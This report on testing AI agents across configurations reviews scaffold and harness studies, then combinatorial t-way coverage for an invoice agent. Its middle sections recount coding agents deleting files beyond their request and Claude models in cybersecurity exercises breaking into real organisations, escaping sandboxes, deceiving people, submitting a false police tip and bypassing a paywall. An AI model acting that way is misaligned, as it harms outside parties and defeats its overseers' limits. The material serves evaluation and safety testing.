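Gringras compared whole scaffolds, while Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five scaffold components: tool use, planning, memory, structured reasoning and reflection (the model reviewing its own progress). The study measures capability, not safety. Most of it uses Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, on school mathematics problems and questions that require facts from several documents.

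Adding components to tool use often lowered the score. Over ten repeats of the document questions, tool use alone scored 0.233 on a scale from 0 to 1, and all five components together scored 0.177. On the mathematics problems, tool use with structured reasoning and reflection did best, solving 43%, compared with 24% for all five components and 22% for tool use alone.

Some components helped or hurt depending on which others were present. In one run on the document questions, adding structured reasoning to tool use alone lowered the score by 0.068, but adding it to tool use, planning and reflection raised the score by 0.094. In the same run, adding reflection to tool use alone also lowered the score by about 0.07, but adding both reflection and structured reasoning lowered it by only 0.013, so testing the two separately would have overestimated the harm of using them together.

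Liu also found contrary evidence. A simple model that gives each component the same effect regardless of which others are present explained about 92% of the variation among the 32 scores on the document questions. If components generally had such fixed effects, testing them one at a time would be enough. But the scores show that tool use alone accounts for about 86% of the variation, and Liu notes that the tool component included the command for submitting an answer, so agents without it were bound to do badly. The good fit is therefore weaker evidence of how the other four components combine.

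The interference weakened in stronger models. Adding reflection to tool use lowered the 8B model's score by 0.072 and raised the 70B version's by the same amount. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.396 with tool use alone and 0.398 with all five components. Only the 8B results on document questions have ten repeats, and none of the largest reversals is statistically significant by itself. The study is fair evidence that components can interact, but it doesn't show how strongly they interact in the models companies use now, or whether safety follows the same pattern.

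### Tool-using agents in two harnesses

Newer models still behave differently in different harnesses when they have to act. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 656 cases from areas such as customer service, legal and financial work, and healthcare. Each model ran three times per case in two harnesses, one associated with its own family, such as Claude Code for Claude Opus 5, and one shared by all five models and built in UK AISI's Inspect software.

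In 86 of the cases, the agent only judged whether a proposed action should go ahead. In the other 570, it had to investigate and then either act or hold back. For example, before refunding a duplicate charge, the agent had to confirm that the charge was a duplicate and qualified for a refund. Software checked the record of tool calls, and a correct refund counted as a failure if the agent had not established these facts first. The success rates are therefore lower than the share of cases that ended well.

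Agents that judged proposed actions accurately often failed when they had to act themselves. In their own harnesses, GLM-5.2 (in ZCode) judged 97.7% of the proposed actions correctly and DeepSeek-V4 judged 96.5% correctly. On tasks with a chain of dependent actions, GLM succeeded in 12.1% of runs and DeepSeek in 65.2%. When Lin and colleagues gave three of the configurations the same cases in both forms, each judged at least 95% correctly but completed at most 52%, so harder cases do not fully explain the gap. Most of the failures arose before the action itself. In nine of the ten configurations, an agent that had the evidence it needed for a single action carried it out correctly at least 93% of the time.

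Changing the harness had a smaller effect on the overall score. On the 570 interactive cases, four of the models scored 2.8 to 4.7 points higher in their own harness, and GLM scored 6.8 points lower in its own. Only the differences for DeepSeek and GLM were clearly larger than chance would produce.

Overall scores can be close even when many individual results differ. Qwen3.8's success rates in its own harness and in Inspect differed by only 2.8 points, but its results differed on 134 of the 570 cases (23.5%). It succeeded on 75 of these only in its own harness and on 59 only in Inspect. Some of these results would probably also differ between two batches of runs in the same harness, so 23.5% is best read as an upper limit on the harness's effect.

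The kind of failure can also change. On single-action tasks, GLM succeeded about as often in both harnesses, 32.1% and 31.3%. In ZCode, it acted too early in 66% of runs and failed to act in 1%, compared with 29% and 37% in Inspect. For the invoice agent, acting too early could mean sending $40,000 to an account that nobody had checked, while failing to act might mean a late fee. The two configurations therefore have very different expected losses.

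### Coding agents that do more than the user asked

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a second study that varies the model and the software around it together. It tests whether agents given harmless requests act outside the scope of the request without permission. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a messy folder that contains two pieces of rubbish and an old file with the only copy of some production passwords. Three of the four agents in the example deleted the passwords.

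Qu and colleagues tested 15 of the 24 possible pairings of four agent products with six models, using 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. Three models ran in all four products, and the table shows how often each did more than it was asked to do.

| Product | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
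| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

Sonnet 4.6's rate was about 25 times higher in Claude Code than in OpenHands. It had the highest rate of the three models in Claude Code and the lowest in Codex CLI, so a company couldn't identify the most restrained model without knowing which product it would run in. Agents in OpenHands completed 74.8% of tasks, slightly more than those in the other products, so their low rates didn't result from doing less work.

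Qu and colleagues attribute the difference to permissions. OpenHands asks before continuing, while the other three products are more permissive by default. This is plausible, but the products also differ in their instructions and tools, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of permissions. A cleaner test would change only the permission policy within one product. The automatic scoring was also somewhat strict. In a sample of 50 runs, it flagged 25 as overeager, and human reviewers agreed on 19. The disputed runs all belonged to one type of scenario and could not account for gaps this large.

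How often a model fails is also a poor guide to how serious its failures are. In Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 did more than it was asked over twice as often as GLM-4.6, but it set off 14 of the traps that Qu and colleagues rated critical, while GLM-4.6 set off 39.

The effect of one setting can depend heavily on the others. In 76 hand-picked scenarios in Claude Code, Qu and colleagues compared prompts that stated what the agent was allowed to do with otherwise identical prompts that did not. Removing the statement raised GLM-4.6's rate from 0% to 17.1%. In the main set of 500 scenarios, where the prompt style, files, distractions and traps also varied, the difference between no statement and an explicit one was only 2.6 percentage points.

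Qu and colleagues regard the larger figure as an upper limit for especially sensitive scenarios. It may also be unstable. When they repeated part of the smaller experiment with MiniMax M2.7, the rate without the statement was 6.6% in one batch and 21.1% in another. An effect measured with all other settings held fixed may be much larger or smaller when those settings change. This is the reason to measure t-way coverage, the share of combinations of any t settings that a suite has tested, as well as to check that each setting appears somewhere.

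### When a result carries over

An average score carries over best to a new scaffold when the model stays the same and still receives the whole task. ReAct met those conditions in Gringras's study, and the overall score changed by less than one point, although refusals changed by five. In the invoice agent's common configuration, where a clerk approves each draft and an error costs $20, the company could reasonably reuse a result after a change like this and allow a margin of a few points.

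Gringras's margin of 2 percentage points is far too wide for rare failures. A rise in the failure rate from one in 500 to one in 50 falls within it, so two configurations could count as equivalent on a benchmark even though one fails ten times as often.

A new test is needed when the company replaces the model, because the same scaffold helped some models and harmed others. One is also needed when the agent gains the power to act without asking, or moves from recommending payments to making them. Any change to which information reaches the model should also be tested. Splitting a task and compaction both change this, but none of the four studies varied compaction separately, so the case for testing it is based on its similarity to task splitting.

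Changes of wording are harder to judge. The company's month-end prompt stresses speed. Lin and colleagues similarly added an urgent tone to 43 cases in which a decisive record was missing, and found no clear effect on whether the three agents they tested went ahead. But a sample of 43 could easily miss a moderate effect, and UK AISI's hacking exercises showed that changing the wording about whether the internet was in bounds could matter a great deal.

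The company can often start with less than a full set of new tests. Gringras recommends tracing a few runs to check that safety-critical instructions reach every call that needs them. If they do, the company can run the same invoices through the old and new configurations and compare the results case by case, counting payments made too early and payments not made separately. Gringras calculated that 500 cases per configuration give an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about 5.8 points from a score of 90%. A comparison of that size can reveal that a result no longer holds in the new configuration, but it can't confirm that a failure rate of one in 500 has stayed the same.

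## Failures in conditions that no test had covered

In 2026, Anthropic discovered that some of its own safety tests, unlike the experiments described so far, had run in a configuration that nobody had chosen. In four incidents, Claude models in cybersecurity exercises gained access to the real computer systems of outside organisations.

### Four exercises with an unplanned internet connection

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of information, called the flag. Irregular, an outside partner, built all the exercises. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

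| Model | Why it looked beyond its target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It chose a route through a public software library | Published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It had failed to find the flag on the intended target | Copied user data from a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, and changed some records |
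| Internal research model | The target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours | Entered an unrelated company's systems, then stopped after recognising that a company was real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It had accidentally made its target unreachable | Entered another organisation's machine, changed its settings and read one person's personal information |

Two of these exercises had clearly become impossible by the time the model looked elsewhere. It is less clear whether the other two had. Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions on the intended target without success, and Anthropic is unsure whether Mythos 5 took the route the exercise's designers intended. The early Opus 4.6 tried to end the task as soon as it lost its target, and seven more times after that, but a second misconfiguration stopped the command from working.

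Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains how the company found the first three cases. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began checking its own records two days later and found the three incidents within a day, in six of 141,006 runs. It had managed to reach two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

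The review had relied on an AI-driven search that missed a batch of runs, including the Opus 4.6 case from January. Anthropic found the batch in August while collecting records for METR, which is to investigate the incidents independently. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model wrote and did, and had Claude review 9.2 million of them. Anthropic found no other case as severe.

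Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this doesn't measure how dangerous the configuration was. A failure rate for that configuration would be based only on the runs in which the connection was open and the model had run out of ways to solve the task.

Apart from the open connection, most of the settings were normal for this kind of test. Developers usually switch off cybersecurity safeguards when they measure hacking ability, since the safeguards would block the exercise. The prompts set no limits on where the model could look for the flag, and the runs took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. A model that got stuck therefore had a reason to search further, could leave the test environment through the open connection, and had no safeguards to stop it.

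Anthropic admits that it had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its scope. It expects that other gaps remain. To narrow them, it is adding tests with thousands of turns, impossible tasks and several agents.

A coverage record might not have revealed the problem, because testers usually record the settings they intended to use. They would have listed these runs as tests with the network closed. The company with the invoice agent could make the same mistake if it recorded "payments connector: sealed copy" without checking that the connector led to the copy.

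### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It reasoned that the models had misidentified their environment, and that the mistake was arguably reasonable because they had been told in the prompt that there was no internet. Anthropic also found it encouraging that the internal research model, the newest of the three, had stopped once it identified its target as real.

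eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that the company had also named two alignment problems by the end of August. In its full assessment in September, Anthropic calls them biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing) and recklessness (being willing to risk harm to finish a task). The company now says it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from what Claude said it believed.

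For part of the new evidence, researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of the original model's actions one at a time, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model's written reasoning clearly did so for only about 1%. The comparison is a little unfair, since the researchers asked the copies directly, while the original model was busy with its task. But the original model's reasoning described 72% of the results as part of the simulation, so it had not simply overlooked the question.

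The researchers also replayed the transcript up to a chosen point, edited the evidence and let the model continue. If a false belief had caused the harm, correcting it should have stopped the model. When they added more signs that the target was real just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, the share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%. An explicit statement that the machine was live on the public internet did stop the model from following its original plan, although in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

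Opus 4.7's behaviour depended more on whether it had permission than on how real the company seemed. The model had already recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise. It interacted with the real site in about 69% of unedited replays, and in 67% when Anthropic added a record showing that the business was long established. A notice on the site forbidding access reduced the figure to 23%, and nearly all of that interaction was reading without changing anything. A direct note from the operator reduced it to zero.

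The most encouraging case in July looked much weaker by September. When Anthropic replayed the internal research model's run from the point where it had stopped, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. The single original run had made a rare outcome look like the model's normal behaviour. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have about a 43% chance of stopping within 100. If its decisions were closely linked, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is nearer the truth.

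The same model behaved very differently when Anthropic's instructions said it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed and it gave a valid reason. It gave up in every replay within four turns of losing its target. In replays that began later, when it was already debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns 40% of the time. Testers can easily vary this setting, for example by running the invoice agent with and without a way to hand back an invoice that it can't match to a supplier.

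A reminder to stay within the named systems stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns came in between. Researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers acknowledging that its actions might do so was near zero after the first of the transcript's two context compactions and jumped to about 40% after the second. Two compactions in one transcript are too few to support a general rule, but they suggest that compaction can change how a model describes its own situation, in either direction.

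The July and September explanations are compatible. The models reached real systems through the open connection, and the replays help explain why they carried on once there. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. But fixing only the connection would leave the same tendencies in place, and they could surface in another configuration.

The replays have limits as evidence. They begin partway through a run, when the context already contains the model's earlier actions, so some of the misbehaviour may just continue what the model was already doing. Other models graded most of the results. Anthropic also looked for signs of hidden doubt in the models' internal activity, but considers those findings weak. Comparisons of replays with and without a single edit are the most persuasive, because grading errors should affect both versions about equally.

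### A difference that pre-release tests barely registered

Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with and one without tasks in which a legitimate obstacle meant the model could earn a reward only by accepting failure. The company suspected that these tasks made the model lazy. The version trained without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests before release, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic usually saw between training runs. Employees found this version much more usable, so Anthropic released it.

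The company now considers the decision a mistake that probably made Mythos 5 less aligned than it would otherwise have been. The company later trained a copy from a midpoint of the same process with a wider set of such tasks. In simulated scenarios designed to provoke biased reasoning, the copy averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10 (worst), compared with about 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

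A less obvious problem with poor coverage is that a test suite with few impossible tasks does a bad job of comparing two models that differ mainly in how they handle such tasks. The released version's small deficit was informative, but Anthropic had little reason from the tests to think the deficit might be much larger in other conditions.

### Recreating the missing condition

After the incidents, Anthropic built new tests in its auditing software, in which one model simulates the environment and adapts to the tested model's actions. One scenario is a misconfigured capture-the-flag exercise whose only solution is on a simulated internet, outside the exercise's stated scope. The researchers counted the runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 took such an action in 82%, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos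 5.1 in 33%. The difference between the two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, is small enough to be due to chance.

A second scenario tested whether models would try to leave their sandbox during software, data and machine learning work that they couldn't finish inside it. The table compares five of the eight models tested.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox in coding work |
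|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The models' ranking differs considerably between the two columns. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox in the coding work but took severely harmful actions in a third of the hacking runs, while Sonnet 4.6 was middling in the hacking exercise and the worst in the coding work. In a third scenario, loosely modelled on the OpenAI incident, none of the eight models carried out the attack. A team with only one of these tests could easily have misjudged which model to worry about.

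The rates are not forecasts of how often the models will cause harm in use. One reason is that the auditing model actively looks for ways to bring out bad behaviour, like an inspector who keeps changing the invoices until the agent pays a wrong one. Its rates are therefore probably higher than a fixed environment would produce.

The models also correctly identify the setting as fake. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model reasoned that at least part of the situation was unreal. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as a simulation in 76% of its harmful runs, and in the other 24% it accepted that the systems were real but described the people as bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after describing the environment as simulated. Recognising the test seems to make the behaviour worse here, so the measured rate may be too high, whereas the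 usual worry is that evaluation awareness makes measured rates too low.

The result is still a concern because a model can mistake a real system for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did. Anthropic suggests that training may encourage this error. Many of its training environments are simulations, so an unsure model may lean towards assuming it is in another one. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model used the simulated setting to excuse reckless or dishonest acts. It was right about the setting in those episodes, but the habit is dangerous once the model has real tools.

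Nobody knows how often the conditions occur in deployment, either. The new tests estimate the failure rate in one unusual condition, but the formula at the start of this report also includes the share of use in which that condition occurs. Even if the 33% figure for Mythos 5.1 were exactly right, the rate of severe harm across all sessions would depend on that share. If one session in 10,000 combined an impossible task with unclear permission, about one session in 30,000 would end in severe harm. If one session in 100 did, the rate would be about one in 300.

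Anthropic thinks behaviour like that in the four incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, where safeguards are running and nobody is asking Claude to attack anything. The safeguards justify some confidence. The lack of a request to attack is a weaker reason, because boundary-crossing also occurred in the company's own coding scenarios, where nobody had asked for an attack. The obstacles in those scenarios were artificial, but employees and customers do give agents tasks that turn out to be impossible.

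### A practice form that failed to load

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes further cases, from more ordinary work, in which models took unintended actions on real websites. The models ran commands on an outside server, submitted sensitive forms, accessed data restricted by a token or a fee, and worked around limits on one of their own web tools. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the four cybersecurity incidents and says they had minimal real-world effect.

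In one evaluation, an unreleased research model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, and the model submitted the real form instead, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Losing the practice form put the model in a configuration the test's designers had not planned for, in which it had the same instructions and open internet access but only the real site to work on.

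None of the invoice agent's seven settings describes this kind of change. The company might test the agent on a sealed copy of its payment system and find no errors in hundreds of runs. If the copy then failed to start and the agent could also reach the live system, it might pay real suppliers from test invoices. The company could check for this by removing the copy in some runs, after making sure the agent couldn't reach the live system.

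Instructions did not reliably prevent unwanted submissions. In another evaluation, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final step of a form, but it submitted the form several times because it expected one more confirmation page. In a separate case, the instructions had a gap. Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected webpages, including a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. It submitted a tip claiming to remember someone matching the description near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect.

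The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the instructions in that case ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. More explicit wording might have helped, as it did in UK AISI's hacking exercises. But the model also misread the confirmation page, which shows that a clear rule can fail when the model misjudges which step it has reached.

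Haiku 4.5 sent the tip on July 18. The harm was small partly because the police system's spam filter, which had nothing to do with the test, kept the tip from reaching the homicide investigators. Anthropic found the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7, a delay that the department called unacceptable.

Many of the October cases began with an unclear or impossible task, as the cybersecurity incidents had. Search Engine Journal also reports Anthropic's point that public benchmarks for web search normally run on the live internet. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026), a report in the Japanese trade press, says that Anthropic runs evaluation tasks hundreds or thousands of times, which brings out rare behaviour. Such repetition is good practice in a sealed environment, but on a live site it can make an unlikely mistake probable. If a model wrongly submits a form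 once in 1,000 attempts, 1,000 runs have about a 63% chance of producing at least one real submission.

### Tests, internal work and customers

Almost all of these failures happened in tests, including the four cybersecurity incidents, the practice form failure, and Haiku 4.5's repeated submissions. The false tip came from automatically generated example tasks, not from a customer's request.

In another test, UK AISI researchers working with Mythos 5 deliberately opened the network and turned off the cybersecurity safeguards. The model took unauthorised actions on the live internet, but the institute found no escape from the sandbox and no resulting harm, eSecurity Planet reports. This case differs from the four incidents because the testers knew which configuration they were running.

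Some of the October cases came from Anthropic's internal use. In one, Mythos 5 was helping a company researcher and queried a state agency's database without paying the fee, using a token that the agency's public dashboard gives to every visitor. This is probably the case reported in The Business Times' *Anthropic's Claude accessed Georgia state vote count data behind paywall* (2026), in which Claude obtained total voter counts. Anthropic said that the model had not entered the state's voter registration system or altered any voting records. Internal use is closer to deployment than a test is, because the tasks and their consequences are real, but a company's researchers may use different tools and permissions from its customers.

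There is less evidence from customers. In *Claude “Hacked” My Website (But It Didn’t Go Rogue)*, Furze describes giving Claude Code what looked like a simple task involving his own website. The agent went to extreme lengths to finish it, took advantage of some of his lapses and overstepped clear boundaries. He considers the incident mostly his own fault and expects such accidents to become more common. We can't tell from one user's account how much his set-up contributed, but it illustrates how a customer's mistakes can become part of the configuration. For example, an old password left in a folder gives an agent access that isn't on any list of its permissions, and a developer's test environment is unlikely to include such a password.

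The shortage of customer cases is weak evidence that customers have few failures. Anthropic could search hundreds of millions of its own transcripts, but its first search still missed a six-month-old incident. A company that runs an invoice agent may keep far less complete records and learn of a wrong payment only when a supplier complains.

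## Measuring coverage over combinations of settings

In Anthropic's cybersecurity exercises, models entered real systems when several conditions coincided. Testing each condition separately might not have revealed this behavior. Software engineers faced the same problem long before language models existed. One of their methods, combinatorial testing, uses a small number of tests that together cover every combination of values for any small group of settings.

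### Why small combinations find most software faults

The method works because most faults in ordinary software need only a few conditions to trigger them. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, counted how many conditions had to hold at once to cause a failure. If a microwave oven fails only when the power is on high and the timer is at 20 minutes, the count is two, and testing every pair of values would expose the fault.

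Kuhn and his colleagues analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. Testing all pairs of conditions would have caught 97% of the faults in 109 medical device recalls, and the most complex fault needed four conditions. In an early web browser and web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the failures, and none needed more than six. According to *Combinatorial testing*, a web page from NIST, the US standards agency where Kuhn worked, nobody has since found a failure that needed more than six conditions.

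One explanation is that most decisions in a program depend on only a few conditions. An instruction such as "if the amount is over $10,000 and the supplier is new, ask for approval" uses two. A tutorial from SBA Research (2019) compares the fault data with 7,685 such instructions in aircraft software and finds a similar pattern in the number of conditions per instruction and per fault.

Only 109 of the 342 device recalls had enough detail for a count, and the more complicated faults may be the ones people describe badly. Kuhn's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* calls the evidence from six studies "certainly not conclusive" and notes that one of them used errors researchers had planted. Results also vary within a single system. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo reviewed several systems, including NASA's Remote Agent, an early AI program that planned a spacecraft's operations. Tests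 of all pairs found over 80% of Remote Agent's bugs in two categories of planning fault but only about half of the bugs in its engine and interfaces.

### What t-way coverage measures

The letter t stands for the number of settings in a combination, so pairs are 2-way and triples are 3-way.

t-way coverage = combinations of t values that appear in at least one test ÷ all possible combinations of t values

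The t-way coverage of a set of tests is the percentage of possible combinations of t values, each from a different setting, that appear in at least one test. Testers can calculate it from a list of their tests, without running the system. A covering array is a set of tests that reaches 100% coverage for a chosen t.

NIST's *Combinatorial coverage examples* (2016) reports the combinatorial coverage of real test suites that were not designed to achieve it. The table shows four of them.

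| Test suite | Pairs | Triples | Fours | Fives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft control | 94% | 83% | 67% | 54% |
| Aircraft system | 100% | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| Train control | 83% | 55% | 32% | 18% |
| Data analytics (one of six suites) | 12% | 1% | – | – |

The spacecraft suite had 7,489 tests for a system with 82 variables. Engineers had carefully designed it to test normal operation, faults and performance, but it left out a third of the combinations of four values.

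Kuhn, Kacker and Lei's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* reports that the same suite included every combination of values for 82% of the pairs of variables. This figure is easy to confuse with the 94%. If a pair has four possible combinations and the tests include three, those three count toward the 94%, but the pair does not count toward the 82%. Anyone who publishes a coverage score should therefore also give the formula.

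Coverage is a useful measure only if test suites with higher coverage find more faults. In *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026) checked this with 295,624 test suites for eight open-source projects and concluded that the share of value combinations covered is a valid predictor of fault detection. The projects were conventional programs, so the result supports using the measure for the software around a model more directly than for the model itself.

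### Twelve tests for the invoice agent

The invoice agent's seven settings form 21 pairs, which have 153 combinations of values in total. The connector and permission pair, for instance, has 4 × 3 = 12. Each test fixes all seven settings, so it covers one combination from each pair, or 21 of the 153. The four tests that would include every value of every setting can cover at most 84 combinations, or 55%.

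Twelve tests can cover all 153 pairs of values. No smaller set can, because connector and permission alone have 12 combinations and each test covers only one of them. Each digit in the codes below gives the value of one setting, numbered from 0, and the settings follow the order of the first table in this report.

| Code | Connectors up to | Permission | Context | Prompt | Model | Network | Safeguards |
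|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0000100 | Files | Read only | Fresh | Standard | New | Company | Full |
| 0111010 | Files | Approval | Compacted | Finance | Current | Open | Full |
| 0222001 | Files | No approval | Long | Month-end | Current | Company | Reduced |
| 1012011 | Email | Read only | Compacted | Month-end | Current | Open | Reduced |
| 1120100 | Email | Approval | Long | Standard | New | Company | Full |
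| 1201001 | Email | No approval | Fresh | Finance | Current | Company | Reduced |
| 2021000 | Accounting | Read only | Long | Finance | Current | Company | Full |
| 2102011 | Accounting | Approval | Fresh | Month-end | Current | Open | Reduced |
| 2210111 | Accounting | No approval | Compacted | Standard | New | Open | Reduced |
| 3001111 | Payments | Read only | Fresh | Finance | New | Open | Reduced |
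| 3112100 | Payments | Approval | Compacted | Month-end | New | Company | Full |
| 3220010 | Payments | No approval | Long | Standard | Current | Open | Full |

At the prices quoted earlier for one pass through a set of software tasks, testing 12 configurations would cost roughly $9,000 to $11,000, compared with at least $620,000 for all 864.

The array covers a much smaller share of triples, or combinations of three values. The settings have 677 triples, and each test includes 35, so 12 tests can cover at most 420. Because some triples repeat across tests, this array covers 381, or 56%.

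One of the missing triples is payments with no approval and a compacted context (3, 2, 1), the configuration with the highest expected loss in the earlier example. The tests include each pair within it. Payments without approval are in the last test, payments with a compacted context are in the one before it, and a compacted context without approval is in 2210111. The tests would miss a fault that occurs only when all three conditions hold, even though the company would have 100% pairwise coverage.

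The simplest remedy is a thirteenth test with those three values. Covering every triple takes at least 36 tests (4 × 3 × 3). Covering every combination of values for six settings, the largest number in the fault data, takes at least 432 tests, which is half the full grid. High-strength arrays therefore reduce the number of tests only modestly for a system with seven settings. The reduction grows quickly with more settings, because the number of tests rises only with the logarithm of the number of settings. For a system with 20 inputs of ten values each, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo cite a tool that covers all pairs in 180 tests, out of 10²⁰ possible combinations.

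A company that can't run a whole array can still cover most of its pairs with fewer tests. *SeqTG* (2026) reports that two widely used tools devote about 40% of their tests to the last 10% of pairs. Stopping early is reasonable as long as the dangerous combinations come first, but a generator can't prioritize those combinations unless someone specifies them.

Testers can also test every combination of a few suspect settings. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) describes an experiment that tests all eight combinations of three on/off factors: pressure to meet a goal, a compaction summary that leaves out the agent's prohibitions, and access to a tool whose use would break them. These closely match the invoice agent's month-end prompt, compacted context and payments connector. However, when the prohibitions stay in place, the agent keeps its full history instead of getting a summary, so a difference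 in behaviour could come from summarising in general rather than from losing the prohibitions. Adding a condition with a summary that keeps the prohibitions would separate the two explanations.

### Impossible combinations, order and repeated runs

Some combinations can't occur, and testers call the rules that exclude them constraints. Suppose the company's software prevents the payments connector from starting while safeguards are reduced. This removes 108 of the 864 configurations and one of the 153 pairs, and it makes test 3001111 impossible to run. Deleting that test would lose four permitted pairs that no other test covers, such as payments in a fresh session. Changing its last digit to 0, for full safeguards, keeps those four pairs, and the 12 tests then cover all 152 permitted pairs. Most array generators accept constraints and make such adjustments automatically.

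A constraint should describe what the system can't do, which may differ from what its owners intend it not to do. In Anthropic's exercises, a tester who had marked "open internet" as impossible would have excluded the condition that let the models out.

In *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) count a prohibition on using a tool as covered by tests only when the record contains a refusal, a block or an attempted call. The absence of a call is not enough, because the agent may never have had a reason to make one. They tried to provoke prohibited calls in ten workflows built with OpenAI's agent software and succeeded in 23 of 248 cases.

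Ordinary covering arrays also ignore the order of events, which Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo list as a limit of the method. An agent may behave differently if a supplier's bank details change before a compaction instead of after it. A sequence covering array includes every ordering of any t events. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing*, Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues used one to rearrange the answers to multiple-choice questions. Four answers have 24 possible orders, but six of these are enough to include every ordering of any three answers. The researchers tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, now a very old model, and in several cases it changed its answer in half or more of the rearranged versions. Six tests would also cover every ordering of any three of these four events: a hold instruction, a compaction, a change of bank details and a payment timeout.

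Randomness is a bigger problem for agents than for most software. A covering array guarantees that at least one test includes a given pair of settings, but a model may pass that test once and fail it later. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) found that some prompts that had produced no failures in five attempts did produce failures when the model answered them more times.

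A coverage record for an agent should therefore include the number of runs for each combination. The company could use a different invoice in each run to vary the language while repeating the settings. The rarer the failure the company wants to rule out, the more runs a configuration needs.

### Measures made for agents

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) finds no widely accepted standard for when an agent has been tested enough. Teams rely on their own judgement about edge cases and acceptable failure rates, so their results are hard to compare. Several researchers have proposed measures based on an agent's behaviour to complement those based on its configuration.

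Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, divides coverage into five parts, each scored from 0 to 1.

| Part | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Tools | Tools called ÷ tools available |
| Paths | Distinct sequences of actions seen ÷ estimated number of possible sequences |
| States | 1 − e^(−n/λ), where n is the number of distinct states seen and λ is the number expected for that kind of agent |
| Boundaries | Extreme input values tried ÷ extreme input values listed |
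| Models | Models tested ÷ models the agent is meant to support |

The overall score is the fifth root of the product of the parts, so a zero in any part makes the whole score zero.

If the invoice agent has ten tools and the tests call three, its tool coverage is 0.3. Bhardwaj points out that this formula doesn't account for how the agent uses a tool. A single $5 payment to a familiar supplier counts as much as a thousand varied payments. He relies on the boundary score to add variety, but that score measures coverage of extreme inputs, such as a payment of zero. An agent could score 1 on both tools and boundaries without making a payment in a compacted context.

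The path score needs an estimate of how many sequences of actions exist, since nobody can list them all. Bhardwaj borrows a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have yet to see:

estimated total = d + f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂)

Here d is the number of distinct paths seen, f₁ the number seen once and f₂ the number seen twice. If the tests produce 40 distinct paths, 12 of them once and 6 twice, the estimate is 40 + 144 ÷ 12 = 52, and coverage is 77%. If the next run follows a new path, the estimate rises to about 55 and coverage falls to 74%. The drop makes sense because a new path is evidence that more remain, but it may confuse a manager who expects the score to rise with every test.

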